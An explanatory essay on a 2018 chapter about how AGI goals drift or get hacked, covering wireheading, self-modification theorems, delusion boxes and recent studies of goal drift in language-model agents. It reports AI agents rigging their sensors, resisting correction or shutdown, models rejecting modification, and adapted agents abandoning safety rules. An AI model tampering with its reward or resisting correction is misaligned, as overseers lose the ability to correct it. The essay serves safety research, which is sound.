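# "Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents" by Herd, Read, O'Reilly and Jilk: how an AI's goals may drift or be changed

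## What the 2018 chapter argues and the terms it uses

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* is a 2018 book chapter in which Seth Herd, Stephen Read, Randall O'Reilly and David Jilk ask how an artificial agent's goals might change after its designers finish building it. It is chapter 15 of *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, a collection that Roman Yampolskiy edited for CRC Press, and is eight pages long, including references. It presents arguments but no experiments or theorems of its own. The agents it discusses are forms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide variety of mental tasks.

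Herd and colleagues start from a worry, already common in 2018, that an AGI smarter than people could be very dangerous and that nobody can count on confining it indefinitely against its wishes. The usual answer was to build AGI with goals friendly to humans. Herd and colleagues argue that even if this succeeds, the success may not last. Any learning may change an AGI's effective goals, meaning the goals its behaviour actually serves, whatever its designers wrote into it. An AGI that can edit its own mental structure may change its goals on purpose. If it can choose its surroundings, or even just direct its own attention, it may reshape its picture of the world until its goals seem to be met when they are not.

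This runs against a standard expectation in the field that an AGI will protect its goals by default. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists goal preservation among the aims that many different agents would share, because an agent is more likely to get what it wants if its future versions still want the same thing. The chapter is about how an AGI might fail to preserve its goals, either because it doesn't notice them changing or because the argument doesn't apply to its kind of agent.

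### The authors and the project behind the chapter

When the chapter came out, three of its four authors studied the brain and behaviour professionally. Herd worked in computational cognitive neuroscience from a PhD in 2006 until the end of 2022, building neural network models of how the brain sees, remembers and decides. Herd now works full-time on AI alignment at the Astera Institute, according to the online biography *Seth Herd*. O'Reilly was a professor of psychology and neuroscience at the University of Colorado Boulder when the chapter was published, then moved to the University of California, Davis, in 2019 and started a post at Astera in 2021, according to O'Reilly's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). The website of O'Reilly's research group, the CCN Lab, lists Herd as a former doctoral student. Read is a professor of social psychology at the University of Southern California and builds neural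 network models of motivation and personality, according to USC Dornsife's *About Steve*.

Jilk is a software entrepreneur with a computer science degree from MIT. According to a biography from DrupalCon, a software conference, Jilk co-founded eCortex, a company that builds neural network brain models for defence and intelligence research. An early investor wrote in *eCortex what could computers do if they could see* (2006) that O'Reilly was the other founder. Herd later ran the company.

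The chapter's vocabulary comes from Herd's research project on the stability of brain-like motivation, for which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, recommended a grant of $98,400. *AI Researcher Seth Herd* (Kumar, 2016) describes the team's plan to put a neural network model of human decision-making into a highly simplified environment and observe whether its motivations or concepts shifted as it learned. The page already uses the terms "motivational drift" and "representational drift". The team spent the first year on theory and planned to run the simulations over the next two. The chapter includes no results from these simulations, so its claims about drift rest on human behavior and on reasoning about mechanisms.

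### Why the argument starts from human minds

The 2018 chapter draws on *Anthropomorphic Reasoning about Neuromorphic AGI Safety*, which the same four authors published in 2017. Neuromorphic AGI is AGI that imitates the essential computations of the human brain. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes it from AGI that engineers build from the ground up and from whole brain emulation, which aims to create a working copy of a brain in software.

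The 2017 paper argues that neuromorphic AGI is an exception to the rule that treating a machine as if it were a person is bad reasoning. A machine that shares the computations behind human motivation should also share some of the resulting behaviour, so psychology becomes evidence about it. Designers could use that evidence to foresee dangers and plan the machine's training. The paper emphasizes the basic drives that make people seek out other people. It suggests that intelligence may need such drives to develop, and that they could also provide a basis for friendly behaviour. It proposes working out how human social instincts operate, building them into the machine, and then raising it among people. Jilk restates the view in a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, which calls for AGI that is brain-like throughout and not only in how it perceives.

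Everitt and colleagues call the idea controversial. They cite Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, who object that even an exact copy of a decent person's brain might not behave decently if its surroundings and abilities were very different. A looser imitation could be worse, because it might not reproduce whatever keeps human brains in check. The 2017 paper replies that engineers will probably find it hard to prove anything about any type of AGI, so a lack of proof does not count against this type in particular. That is a fair reply about proof, but it does not address the worry about missing safeguards.

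Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, gives a friendlier assessment in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, revised in January 2026. Byrnes agrees that reverse-engineering human social instincts comes first, and thinks a human upbringing would probably work after that, but doubts that it is necessary or practical. If brain-like software ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could go through twenty years of experience in about a week, and a developer who insisted on thousands of hours of live human company would lose to one who skipped it. Byrnes also argues that if an AGI fell within the human range in every respect, we could infer its behaviour from ours, but it won't, if only because its life experience will differ and its copy of the instincts will be imperfect. Predicting its behaviour therefore requires a detailed account of how instincts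 and experience combine to produce values, which nobody has yet. The chapter's human examples are best read as evidence that a certain kind of mind can change in a certain way, and they are little guide to how often a machine would.

Herd and colleagues also had a practical reason for their choice. The brain is the only working general intelligence available as a reference, and they thought neuroscience was arguably close to supplying a usable template. Given the pressure to make progress quickly, a design with cleaner safety properties may not be a realistic option if it takes much longer to build.

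### The motivation system

The chapter's central term is "motivation system", meaning whatever part of an agent scores possible actions by how well they serve the agent's goals. Agents with different goals can therefore score the same action very differently. Herd and colleagues assume that any intelligent agent has such a system, because an agent with limited resources that thought and acted at random would be unlikely to learn much or get anything done.

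They also assume that the motivation system has to score thoughts, because an agent can't follow every line of reasoning. If every step can continue in ten ways, there are a million lines to follow six steps ahead and ten billion ten steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further. An agent therefore has to judge which thoughts are worth having before it has them, and do so with little computation. Much of the chapter's later argument depends on this point, because a safeguard that is practical for an occasional large decision may take far too much computation to use at every step of the agent's thinking.

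Writers on AGI safety have often pictured the agent as a goal maximiser, which has an explicit, fixed goal and picks the action it predicts will best achieve it. The agent needs an internal representation of the goal to compare with predicted outcomes. If the goal is a world with more diamonds, the agent predicts how many diamonds each available action would lead to and takes the action with the most.

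People and other mammals seem to work more like reinforcement learners, which learn to repeat what has led to reward. When a hungry animal finds food, one subsystem of its brain registers the success and releases dopamine, a chemical messenger. The dopamine strengthens the connections behind the actions that led to the food, making the animal more likely to repeat those actions in similar circumstances. The leading hypothesis, for which the chapter cites the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher, is that the dopamine signal tracks how far a reward exceeds or falls short of what the animal expected. The animal has many goals, which are implicit in how strongly different things reward it and need not be stated explicitly anywhere in this system.

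When the chapter turns to deliberate change it describes the reinforcement learner more formally, as an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted sum of future rewards:

value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This agent scores an action by the reward it expects to receive, whereas a goal maximiser scores the state of the world that the action leads to.

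The formal description does not quite match the account of the hungry animal. Past rewards can shape an animal's habits without making it plan to get reward. But an agent that actually computes the sum above has a reason to favour anything that raises it, including tampering with the source of the reward. Herd and colleagues move from one description to the other without comment, although the danger of deliberate change depends very much on which one fits the machine.

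### Two ways of scoring an option

Agents also differ in how they arrive at a score. In model-free evaluation, the agent uses a stored value learned from past reward, without predicting what will happen. In model-based evaluation, the agent predicts the outcome and then values it.

Someone deciding where to have lunch feels drawn to the corner café because it has been good fifty times. This is model-free evaluation, which relies on a value stored from past experience. If a colleague mentions that the cook left last week, a model-based evaluator imagines today's meal with a different cook, does not much like it, and goes elsewhere. The stored value stays the same until the person eats bad lunches there, so someone acting on habit may return several more times before the habit fades.

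The model-based method adapts faster but takes far more computation. Herd and colleagues report the prevailing view in neuroscience that people use it for only some of their decisions. They also describe a proposal that people use model-free values to prune the tree of possibilities while they plan. Stored values can also attach to very abstract things, and Herd and colleagues give "truth" and "doing rewarding new things" as examples.

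A goal maximiser is model-based by design. A reinforcement learner can be model-based or model-free, and humans use both methods. The argument that agents will protect their goals assumes, as Everitt and colleagues explain, that an agent predicts what would happen if its goals changed and judges that future by its current goals. The agent rejects the change because it predicts that its current goals would not be met. A model-free agent does not make this comparison, so the argument does not apply to it.

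### Four kinds of goal change

Herd and colleagues classify goal changes by whether they happen by accident or by the agent's own choice, and by whether they affect the agent's motivation system or its representation of the world. That representation consists of the concepts and perceptions the agent uses to interpret what is going on. The table gives a human example of each combination.

| | Change in motivation | Change in representation |
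|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Motivation drift: a person learns to like mushrooms | Representation drift: a person comes to count cows as pets, and so starts to protect them |
| Deliberate | Motivation hacking: a person takes a drug for the euphoria | Representation hacking: a person plays a video game for successes that exist only on the screen |

The cow example shows why the chapter uses the term "effective goals". Someone who follows the rule "protect pets" can keep its exact wording and still start behaving differently, because they now count more animals as pets. In the mushroom example, by contrast, the person develops a new liking.

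In both kinds of hacking, the agent aims to make its goals easier to satisfy. The chapter's umbrella term for both is "wireheading", from a 1969 science-fiction story by Larry Niven about electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. Some other authors use the word only for tampering with reward or evidence, so a claim about wireheading in one paper may not apply to wireheading in another.

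The cells can overlap. Herd and colleagues offer Buddhism as an example of representation hacking, since it teaches people to reinterpret what happens to them, but concede that it probably crosses into motivation hacking. The line between accident and choice can also blur. Everitt and colleagues mention an AGI that corrupts its own reward function as a side effect of trying to improve itself, which means it chose the edit without choosing the new goal. The scheme covers only changes that arise within the agent. Developers also change a system's goals when they retrain it, and an intruder might do so too. The chapter mentions outside interference only to warn that people might exploit a rigid definition of whom an AGI should obey.

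Herd and colleagues conclude that designers face a dilemma. In their view, a brain-like motivation system greatly reduces representation drift but risks motivation drift and both kinds of hacking. Hard-wired goals, which learning cannot alter, rule out motivation drift and make hacking less likely, but they risk catastrophic representation drift. They add that preventing hacking seems to require giving up the efficiency of model-free evaluation.

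## Accidental change through learning

People's preferences change easily. They learn to enjoy unfamiliar food, switch political sides, and sometimes go from hating drugs to using them and back again. According to Herd and colleagues, this happens because anything that reliably predicts a reward can become rewarding itself, and people then pursue it directly.

### How a means becomes an end

People can learn to value things with no direct biological use. They can't eat money, for example, but they work hard for it and feel pleased to get it. The neuroscientist Read Montague called this ability a "superpower", a term the 2018 chapter borrows. The philosopher Andy Clark, in a review quoted in Bownds's *Are ideas like food and sex?* (2007), describes it as a capacity to make choices that seem to value biologically arbitrary things. Montague thought no other species could rival it, according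 to a review in American Scientist. It saves a great deal of thought, because a person can work for wages without picturing every meal the wages will buy. Herd and colleagues also think it is dangerous. For example, people pursue wealth, redecorating and even stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry.

The chapter gives no formula for this, but a simple rule of the kind common in models of reward learning shows how it could work. Suppose an agent gets food, worth 1, every time it hands over a coin. It keeps a stored value V for the coin, which starts at 0. After each meal it moves V halfway towards the reward it has just received:

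V ← V + 0.5(1 − V)

The term in brackets is the gap between the reward and what the agent expected, and 0.5 is the learning rate. V rises to 0.5 after the first meal, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. By then the agent values a coin almost as much as food, and will work for one when there is no food in sight. If a lever delivers coins, the agent can learn to value the lever too.

Now suppose the coin stops buying food. A model-based evaluator whose model includes this change predicts no meal and immediately drops the coin's value to 0. A model-free evaluator still stores a value of 0.875, which only experience will lower. Each failed purchase halves the value, to about 0.44, then 0.22, then 0.11.

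I think a critic would be right to say that no goal has changed in the coin example as described so far. The agent wanted food all along, V was a forecast about food, and the agent corrected the forecast when it turned out to be wrong. But two things complicate this objection.

First, while the stale value lasts, the agent works for coins that buy nothing, so its effective goals have changed even if its underlying desire has not. This continues until experience corrects the value, which never happens if the agent hoards its coins and so never finds out that the shop refuses them.

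Second, human likings often don't behave like forecasts of reward. A stamp collector doesn't like stamps because of a mistaken belief that they will bring food. Herd and colleagues say that things which predict reward acquire "direct reinforcement value", which suggests a value that could survive even clear evidence that the original reward has gone. The rule above doesn't produce such a value. That would take a further mechanism to separate the value from the forecast, and the chapter doesn't specify one. Its case for lasting motivation drift therefore rests on the human examples.

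The chapter considers hard-wiring the agent's goals as the remedy. Such an agent can learn that coins lead to food, but it cannot store any value for the coin. Each time it considers a coin, it has to follow the whole chain from coin to shop to meal, and only the meal has value. If the chain breaks, the coin immediately becomes worthless. Herd and colleagues describe hard-wiring as essentially the first and most common proposal in the AGI safety literature. It requires designers to define exactly what they want, which is hard enough for an agent that never changes. An agent that keeps learning will also revise the concepts used in that definition.

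### How a fixed goal can change its meaning

The chapter's main example comes from *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a master's thesis in philosophy. In computer science, an agent's ontology is the set of categories it uses to represent the world. The ontology identification problem is how to connect a goal to those categories so that the goal keeps the same effect when the categories change.

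Pärnpuu imagines a machine whose task is to make as many diamonds as possible. Its designers give it an atomic model of the universe and describe a diamond as carbon atoms bonded in a certain pattern. The machine then learns that the world is made of protons and electrons (in the chapter's version, it learns about quarks). Its goal refers to atoms, which are no longer basic in its model, so something has to translate the goal into the new terms.

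A chemist would find this easy, since carbon is any atom whose nucleus has six protons, but a machine might not. The LessWrong explainer *ontology identification* describes an agent that can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest available explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself made of atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent then tries to increase the number of diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation and stops pursuing them in ours, although nobody has changed the wording of its goal.

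The explainer calls the example unrealistic but argues that a practical machine would meet the same difficulty long before it discovered any new physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds than the one its designers used. Even a sensible translation of the goal into the new representation involves choices that the original goal does not settle. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether a diamond made of it counts depends on what the designers cared about, and they may never have thought about it.

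The chapter's example of cows coming to count as pets involves the same problem with an everyday category. The person has only changed which animals count as pets, without discovering anything about what cows are made of. The category of persons has widened in a similar way. Pärnpuu points out that a few centuries ago, people in several parts of the world did not count slaves as persons.

Freezing the category would not solve the problem, because people's concepts change too. Pärnpuu describes a health-care machine with a strictly biological definition of a human being. If its patients later acquire artificial limbs and brain implants, the machine could harm them because its concept had not changed along with everyone else's.

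The danger of such a change depends partly on whether anyone notices it. Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, who gives the highest danger rating to a goal that has picked up a lot of noise, because people would find the change difficult to detect. He rates a goal too scrambled for the agent to act on as posing little danger. By that standard, a category that gradually expands from cats to cows is more worrying than a machine that suddenly stops making sense.

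Diamonds are also much easier to define than anything people would really want from an AGI. Nobody has a physical description of happiness, and people arguably don't know exactly what they mean by the word. Herd and colleagues imagine an agent that starts by making people happy in conventional ways and so appears benevolent. As it learns more, it decides that forcibly giving people heroin would serve the goal better.

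Designers might add a safeguard, such as telling the agent to "do what I mean" or to ask the person instructing it before taking any step that person could object to. Herd and colleagues argue that such instructions are hardly easier to interpret than the goals they are meant to protect. The agent needs a concept of who that person is, what it means for them to object to something, and what counts as asking. Further learning can alter all of these. In an extreme example from the LessWrong explainer, an agent wants to consult its programmers but has defined them as things made of carbon atoms, and can now find only quantum fields.

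That example is rather artificial. An agent might also come to count silence, or a hurried yes, as approval, and I think this more ordinary failure is more likely to persuade a designer. Herd and colleagues do call it "moderately promising" to have an agent check with, and take directions from, a carefully defined person or group. This approach at least requires far fewer concepts to stay stable than a goal of human happiness does.

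### When a bad goal looks like a changed one

Some of these cases may not involve a change of goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks what people want in ordinary conditions tends to fail once someone optimizes hard for it. An agent with a poor measure of happiness could therefore behave well while it is weak and terribly once it is powerful. This looks like drift from outside, but the agent has only become better at pursuing the same measure.

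The heroin case fits this description well. Herd and colleagues took it from Arbital's *Context disaster*, which tells a longer story about an AI whose programmers train it to produce smiles. At first the AI can only get smiles by doing its work well. Later it learns that heroin would score far higher on its definition of happiness. *Context disaster* explicitly denies that the AI developed in an unstable way, and says the same decision system produced a new problem in a new context. It gives a statistical explanation: an agent searching for the option that scores highest on an imperfect measure also tends to select the options that the measure overrates most, and a wider range of options makes this worse. Pärnpuu makes the same distinction, treating the machine that makes people happy with electrodes as a difficulty related to ontology identification but not part of it.

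One way to distinguish a goal that was bad from the start from one whose representation has drifted is to ask how the agent would have judged the plan before it learned anything new. If the younger agent would have scored the heroin plan highly, the goal was bad from the start. If it would have rejected the plan but later accepted it because "happiness" had come to cover something else, its representation has drifted. By this test, the heroin agent as Arbital describes it has not drifted, but the person who adds cows to the category of pets has, since they would previously have said that a cow wasn't a pet.

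The difference matters to designers because a method that kept an agent's concepts perfectly stable would prevent the first sort of failure but not the heroin plan. Representation drift is still a real possibility, but the chapter's most alarming example is probably not a case of it.

### Drift within a single conversation

Experiments on drift in AI agents mostly use language models, whose goals come from written instructions. In an early study, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of the conversation), was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received news stories and emails favouring the opposite aim.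 For example, a pension trustee might complain about poor returns. No message directly ordered the agent to change its goal.

The drift score compares each run to a baseline run without pressure. If the agent put 80% of its available budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 is the maximum. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds, which varied the messages.

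| System goal, stated in a weak prompt | Range of drift scores across the four models |
|---|---|
| Maximise profits | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Minimise emissions | 0.25 to 0.37 |

These numbers are large, but the weak prompt only stated the goal. When the researchers added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other aim, drift fell significantly in every case. Messages worked better when they appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, harmless and honest. A fund manager whose stakeholders all ask for lower emissions might reasonably give that some weight, so part of the drift under weak prompts may be a sensible reading of a vague instruction.

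A second experiment comes closer to the chapter's idea of motivation drift. Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then checked whether it switched back. They were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an agent adopts a means as a permanent end, much as people do with money. All four models drifted more after longer spells of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a misaligned investment decision in 240 runs, and even after 64 steps it showed only a slight tendency to keep stocks it should have sold.

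The agent seems to have drifted because it imitated its own earlier behavior. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They regard this as only suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

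Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading test with models from 2025, using ten seeds and a stronger prompt. They scored the portfolio at each step instead of cumulatively, so an agent's drift score could return to zero. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Under ordinary pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

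The researchers then gave the newer models a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps, and had them manage the fund for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted drift earlier, generally continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the transcript included a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old holdings.

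The effect also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to rank by medical need. Most models recovered well when given a transcript in which the agent had drifted from this goal, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The study used five seeds and only one setting besides portfolio management, so it is thin evidence about how far inherited drift extends.

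Neither study shows motivation drift in the chapter's full sense. The models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how they respond, did not change, so a new conversation would begin with the original behaviour. The temporary-goal experiment resembles a means turning into an end, but the agent got there by continuing a pattern in its text, not because rewards had strengthened the goal. The inherited drift resembles the coin example even less, because the agent picked it up from another model's record.

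### Agents that keep what they learn

Some newer agents carry lessons from one task to the next, which is closer to what Herd and colleagues had in mind. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. With those notes in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, even though the model's weights had not changed.

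Another of their agents handled customer service for 100 simulated rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, then adopted the rule that refunds bring good ratings. It had behaved safely until about round 60, when it became much less safe. Of the cases in these studies, this one most resembles the coin example. Refunds predicted reward, so the agent began to favour them whether or not they served the business. This could still be described as a mistaken strategy for earning ratings, with the underlying goal unchanged. Across a set of similar cases, telling agents to treat their memories as references and decide independently lowered the rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%.

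Shao and colleagues also studied models that train themselves, which changes their weights. Safety declined in all the models that trained on data they had generated, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one longer run the decline was gradual, unlike the sudden collapse of the customer-service agent. A separate computer-using agent avoided phishing websites before its self-training but not afterwards.

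*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested for similar failures in personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools, again with fixed weights. In each of its 48 task sequences, the agent first adapts to everyday requests, and the researchers then switch off further adaptation and test its safety. The adapted agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while paired agents that had not adapted failed none.

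That contrast exaggerates the usual effect, because the researchers had searched for tests that the adapted agent would fail and its counterpart would pass. Across all the candidate tests they tried, the adapted agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (about 32%), and the others failed 833 (about 24%). This comparison also comes from a search for failures, but it suggests a real, smaller difference. Adaptation also made the agents more useful, raising task completion on the 720 tests from 35.7% to 47.2%.

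Many of the failures came from rules that were applied too broadly. An agent that had usefully combined details from several parts of a user's life for one task might make this a rule for every future task, and then disclose private information to the wrong person. This is somewhat like the widened category of pets, but here a written instruction became broader, and the agent's concept of private information may not have changed at all.

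None of these four studies tests representation drift directly. A direct test would keep the wording of a goal fixed, let the agent learn, and check whether the goal still referred to the same things. Behaviour alone can't show whether the representation changed. The agent that started clicking on phishing sites may have stopped caring about the danger, or it may have stopped recognising those sites as dangerous, and only the second would be a change in representation.

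## Deliberate change by the agent itself

Herd and colleagues think a sufficiently intelligent AGI may well become able to modify itself, and they explain the danger with a thought experiment about a person.

An agent that maximises reward would hack its own motivation system, but a perfect goal maximiser would not. The same reasoning applies to a rational person offered an implant that makes every moment feel profound, beautiful and intensely pleasurable, switches itself off long enough for them to eat and sleep, and has none of the usual drawbacks of drugs. If they want the largest possible sum of future reward, they should accept it, because nothing else will ever feel as good. If they judge the implant by what it would do for their present goals, such as raising a child well, they should refuse, because they would stop caring about those goals.

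Herd and colleagues note that although nobody has tried the implant, people have discovered new pleasures before, so the idea of a new and easy one may already attract them. They could then judge the implant entirely by their present values and still accept it. Judging a change by its current goals protects an agent only if those goals are about something other than pleasure.

Herd and colleagues argue that an AGI in permanent bliss could still threaten humanity, because it would probably edit itself in a way that let it exist for as long as possible, and the only certain way to prevent human interference is to eliminate humans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts self-preservation among the aims that help with almost any goal, so it is not unique to hacked agents. But a hacked agent has also lost whatever friendly goals might have restrained it.

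How dangerous the agent becomes depends on the edit it makes. If it collects reward only while it is running, it may care only about survival. If its new goal rates every possible future as perfect, including one in which it is switched off, it has no reason to resist shutdown. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) mention both outcomes in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* but leave open which conditions would lead to each.

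### How an agent judges a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues ask what an agent would do if it could make any change to itself at any time. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, the rule that scores each outcome between 0 and 1. It could install a function that always returns 1.

Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9, so a constant score of x per step adds up to x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x. Honest play earns it 0.6 a step, for a total of 6. After the rewrite, it awards itself 1 a step, for a total of 10. But it also stops trying to win, so its play earns only 0.1 a step under the original utility function, for a total of 1. Whether the agent chooses the rewrite depends on whether it compares the 6 with the 10 or with the 1.

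| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of honest play | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, assuming its play will not change | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its current goal, allowing for how its play will change | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to install the utility function that always returns 1. Under Theorem 15, an ignorant agent values plans equally if they differ only in how it modifies itself, so it has no desire to tamper with itself, but it may do so by accident, for example by damaging its own circuits. Under Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version will act as well as the original would have,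 by the original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches. It may still edit itself to compute faster, but not in a way that makes it worse at its original goal.

This is the formal basis for the claim that goal maximisers won't hack their own motivation. Herd and colleagues agree that a reinforcement learner could be protected in the same way if it judged the future by its present standard of reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which summarises later research on reward tampering, lists "current-reward optimization" among the designs that remove the incentive to tamper. But Herd and colleagues do not find the argument "entirely compelling", and want to see it tested against more specific designs.

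Realistic agents also resist correction. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function and try to replace it, the agent objects for the same reason it refused to rewrite itself, which is that the replacement looks worse by its current goal. If the designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent has a reason to turn off its own learning.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) deals with this problem by constructing goals under which the agent accepts updates. These goals must also not encourage the agent to change them. The paper's test for this caps the value of a future with a changed goal at the value of the same future with the old goal kept. If the cap alters which actions are best, the goal rewards tampering. In the chess example, the cap lowers the value of rewriting the goal from 10 to 6 for the hedonistic agent, so rewriting no longer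 beats honest play and the goal fails the test.

There is slight evidence of resistance in language models. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) used fine-tuning to give models a description of themselves. Some of these models rejected modifications more often than the originals did, and even a description without preferences or goals could have a self-protective effect. However, the models only chose between options in hypothetical scenarios and could not act on their answers.

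### Small errors that grow

Theorem 16 assumes an agent that always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if its first choice can fall short of the best by a small amount ε. If the agent can modify itself, the most it may be losing by step t is:

worst-case loss = min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

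The loss grows because of discounting. A loss of size L at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × L when the agent makes its first choice, so a small error today can allow a large loss in the distant future. The second term caps the loss, since an agent can't lose more than everything it could have earned.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the worst-case loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. It reaches the ceiling of 10 at about step 67. An agent that tolerates an error of 0.01 could therefore accept an edit that will make it completely useless 66 steps later.

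Imperfect knowledge does not have this effect. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at every step, it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), however long it runs. With ε = 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 0.2. The error does not compound because the agent keeps rejecting edits that score worse on its nearly correct utility function.

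These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not expect every imperfect agent to decline this badly. Their model also leaves out any human who might correct the agent. But any real agent will sometimes choose badly, so Theorem 16 alone is not a good reason to trust one over a long period. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the theorems on goal preservation as conditional results for idealised agents. It leaves open how far they apply to language models that repeatedly revise their own methods of improvement.

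### Faking the evidence

Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule out another way for the chess agent to cheat, called representation hacking. The agent could keep its utility function and alter the program that reports the state of the game. Herd and colleagues imagine an agent that values fluffy bunnies and decides that simulating them is less trouble than maintaining a habitat for real ones.

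Herd et al. cite the popularity of video games as weak evidence that people are drawn to the same thing. Their other example, Buddhism, is doubtful, and not only because it overlaps with motivation hacking. A Buddhist could object that the new view is more accurate than the old one, whereas simulated bunnies only look like real ones.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this kind of cheating with an imaginary "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if it does. Using the box is worth at least P, because a working box delivers the maximum reward of 1. Honest work is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that it earns the maximum whenever there is no box.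 The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the confidence threshold for using the box is about 0.67. The agent may start using the box at a lower confidence, because the calculation is biased toward honest work.

More surprisingly, Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal instead of a reward signal will also use the box. Their goal-seeking agent tries to reach its goal quickly, but the goal is defined over observations, so faked observations can count as success. Suppose the real task takes ten steps and the box can produce the right observations in three. By their formula, the agent will choose the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), which is less than 1%. Herd and colleagues cite Ring and Orseau's paper as one source for the general belief that reinforcement learners would hack their motivation and goal maximisers would not. But the paper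 is mostly about altered inputs, and it doesn't show that goal maximisers are generally protected against them.

Ring and Orseau also consider agents that can die, meaning that their environment can overwrite their code. In a simplified case, the ideal reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This gives some formal support to Herd and colleagues' worry about survival, but the case assumes that the only alternative to the agent's program is one that earns no reward.

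One solution is to define the agent's goal in terms of the state of the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that an agent should score its learned model of the world instead of its observations. Hibbard cares about the happiness of dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen, and so has a reason to avoid any delusion that would hide how they really are. Hibbard can also watch a film without mistaking it for news about the real world. Most people who play video games can make the same distinction, so games are better evidence that people come to value imaginary successes than that they deceive themselves.

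Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but no general proof. The proposal also requires designers to describe the things that matter well enough for the agent to recognise them in a model it has not yet learned. Herd and colleagues similarly conclude that designers must define goals so carefully that simulations can't satisfy them.

Herd and colleagues also compare a goal maximiser to a model-based reinforcement learner, but the protection against reward hacking comes from judging the predicted state of the world by the current goal. Predicting outcomes is not enough, because an agent can correctly predict that a rigged sensor will report the maximum reward, and rig the sensor for that reason.

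### A rule against rigged evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that learns a goal about the world, because such a goal is difficult to write down. The agent treats reward as evidence about a true utility function it does not know. Without further constraints, it has an incentive to rig that evidence.

Suppose a chess agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent could lose on purpose and set its sensor to report +1. That report would convince the agent that losing is worth +1, so it values the plan at +1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

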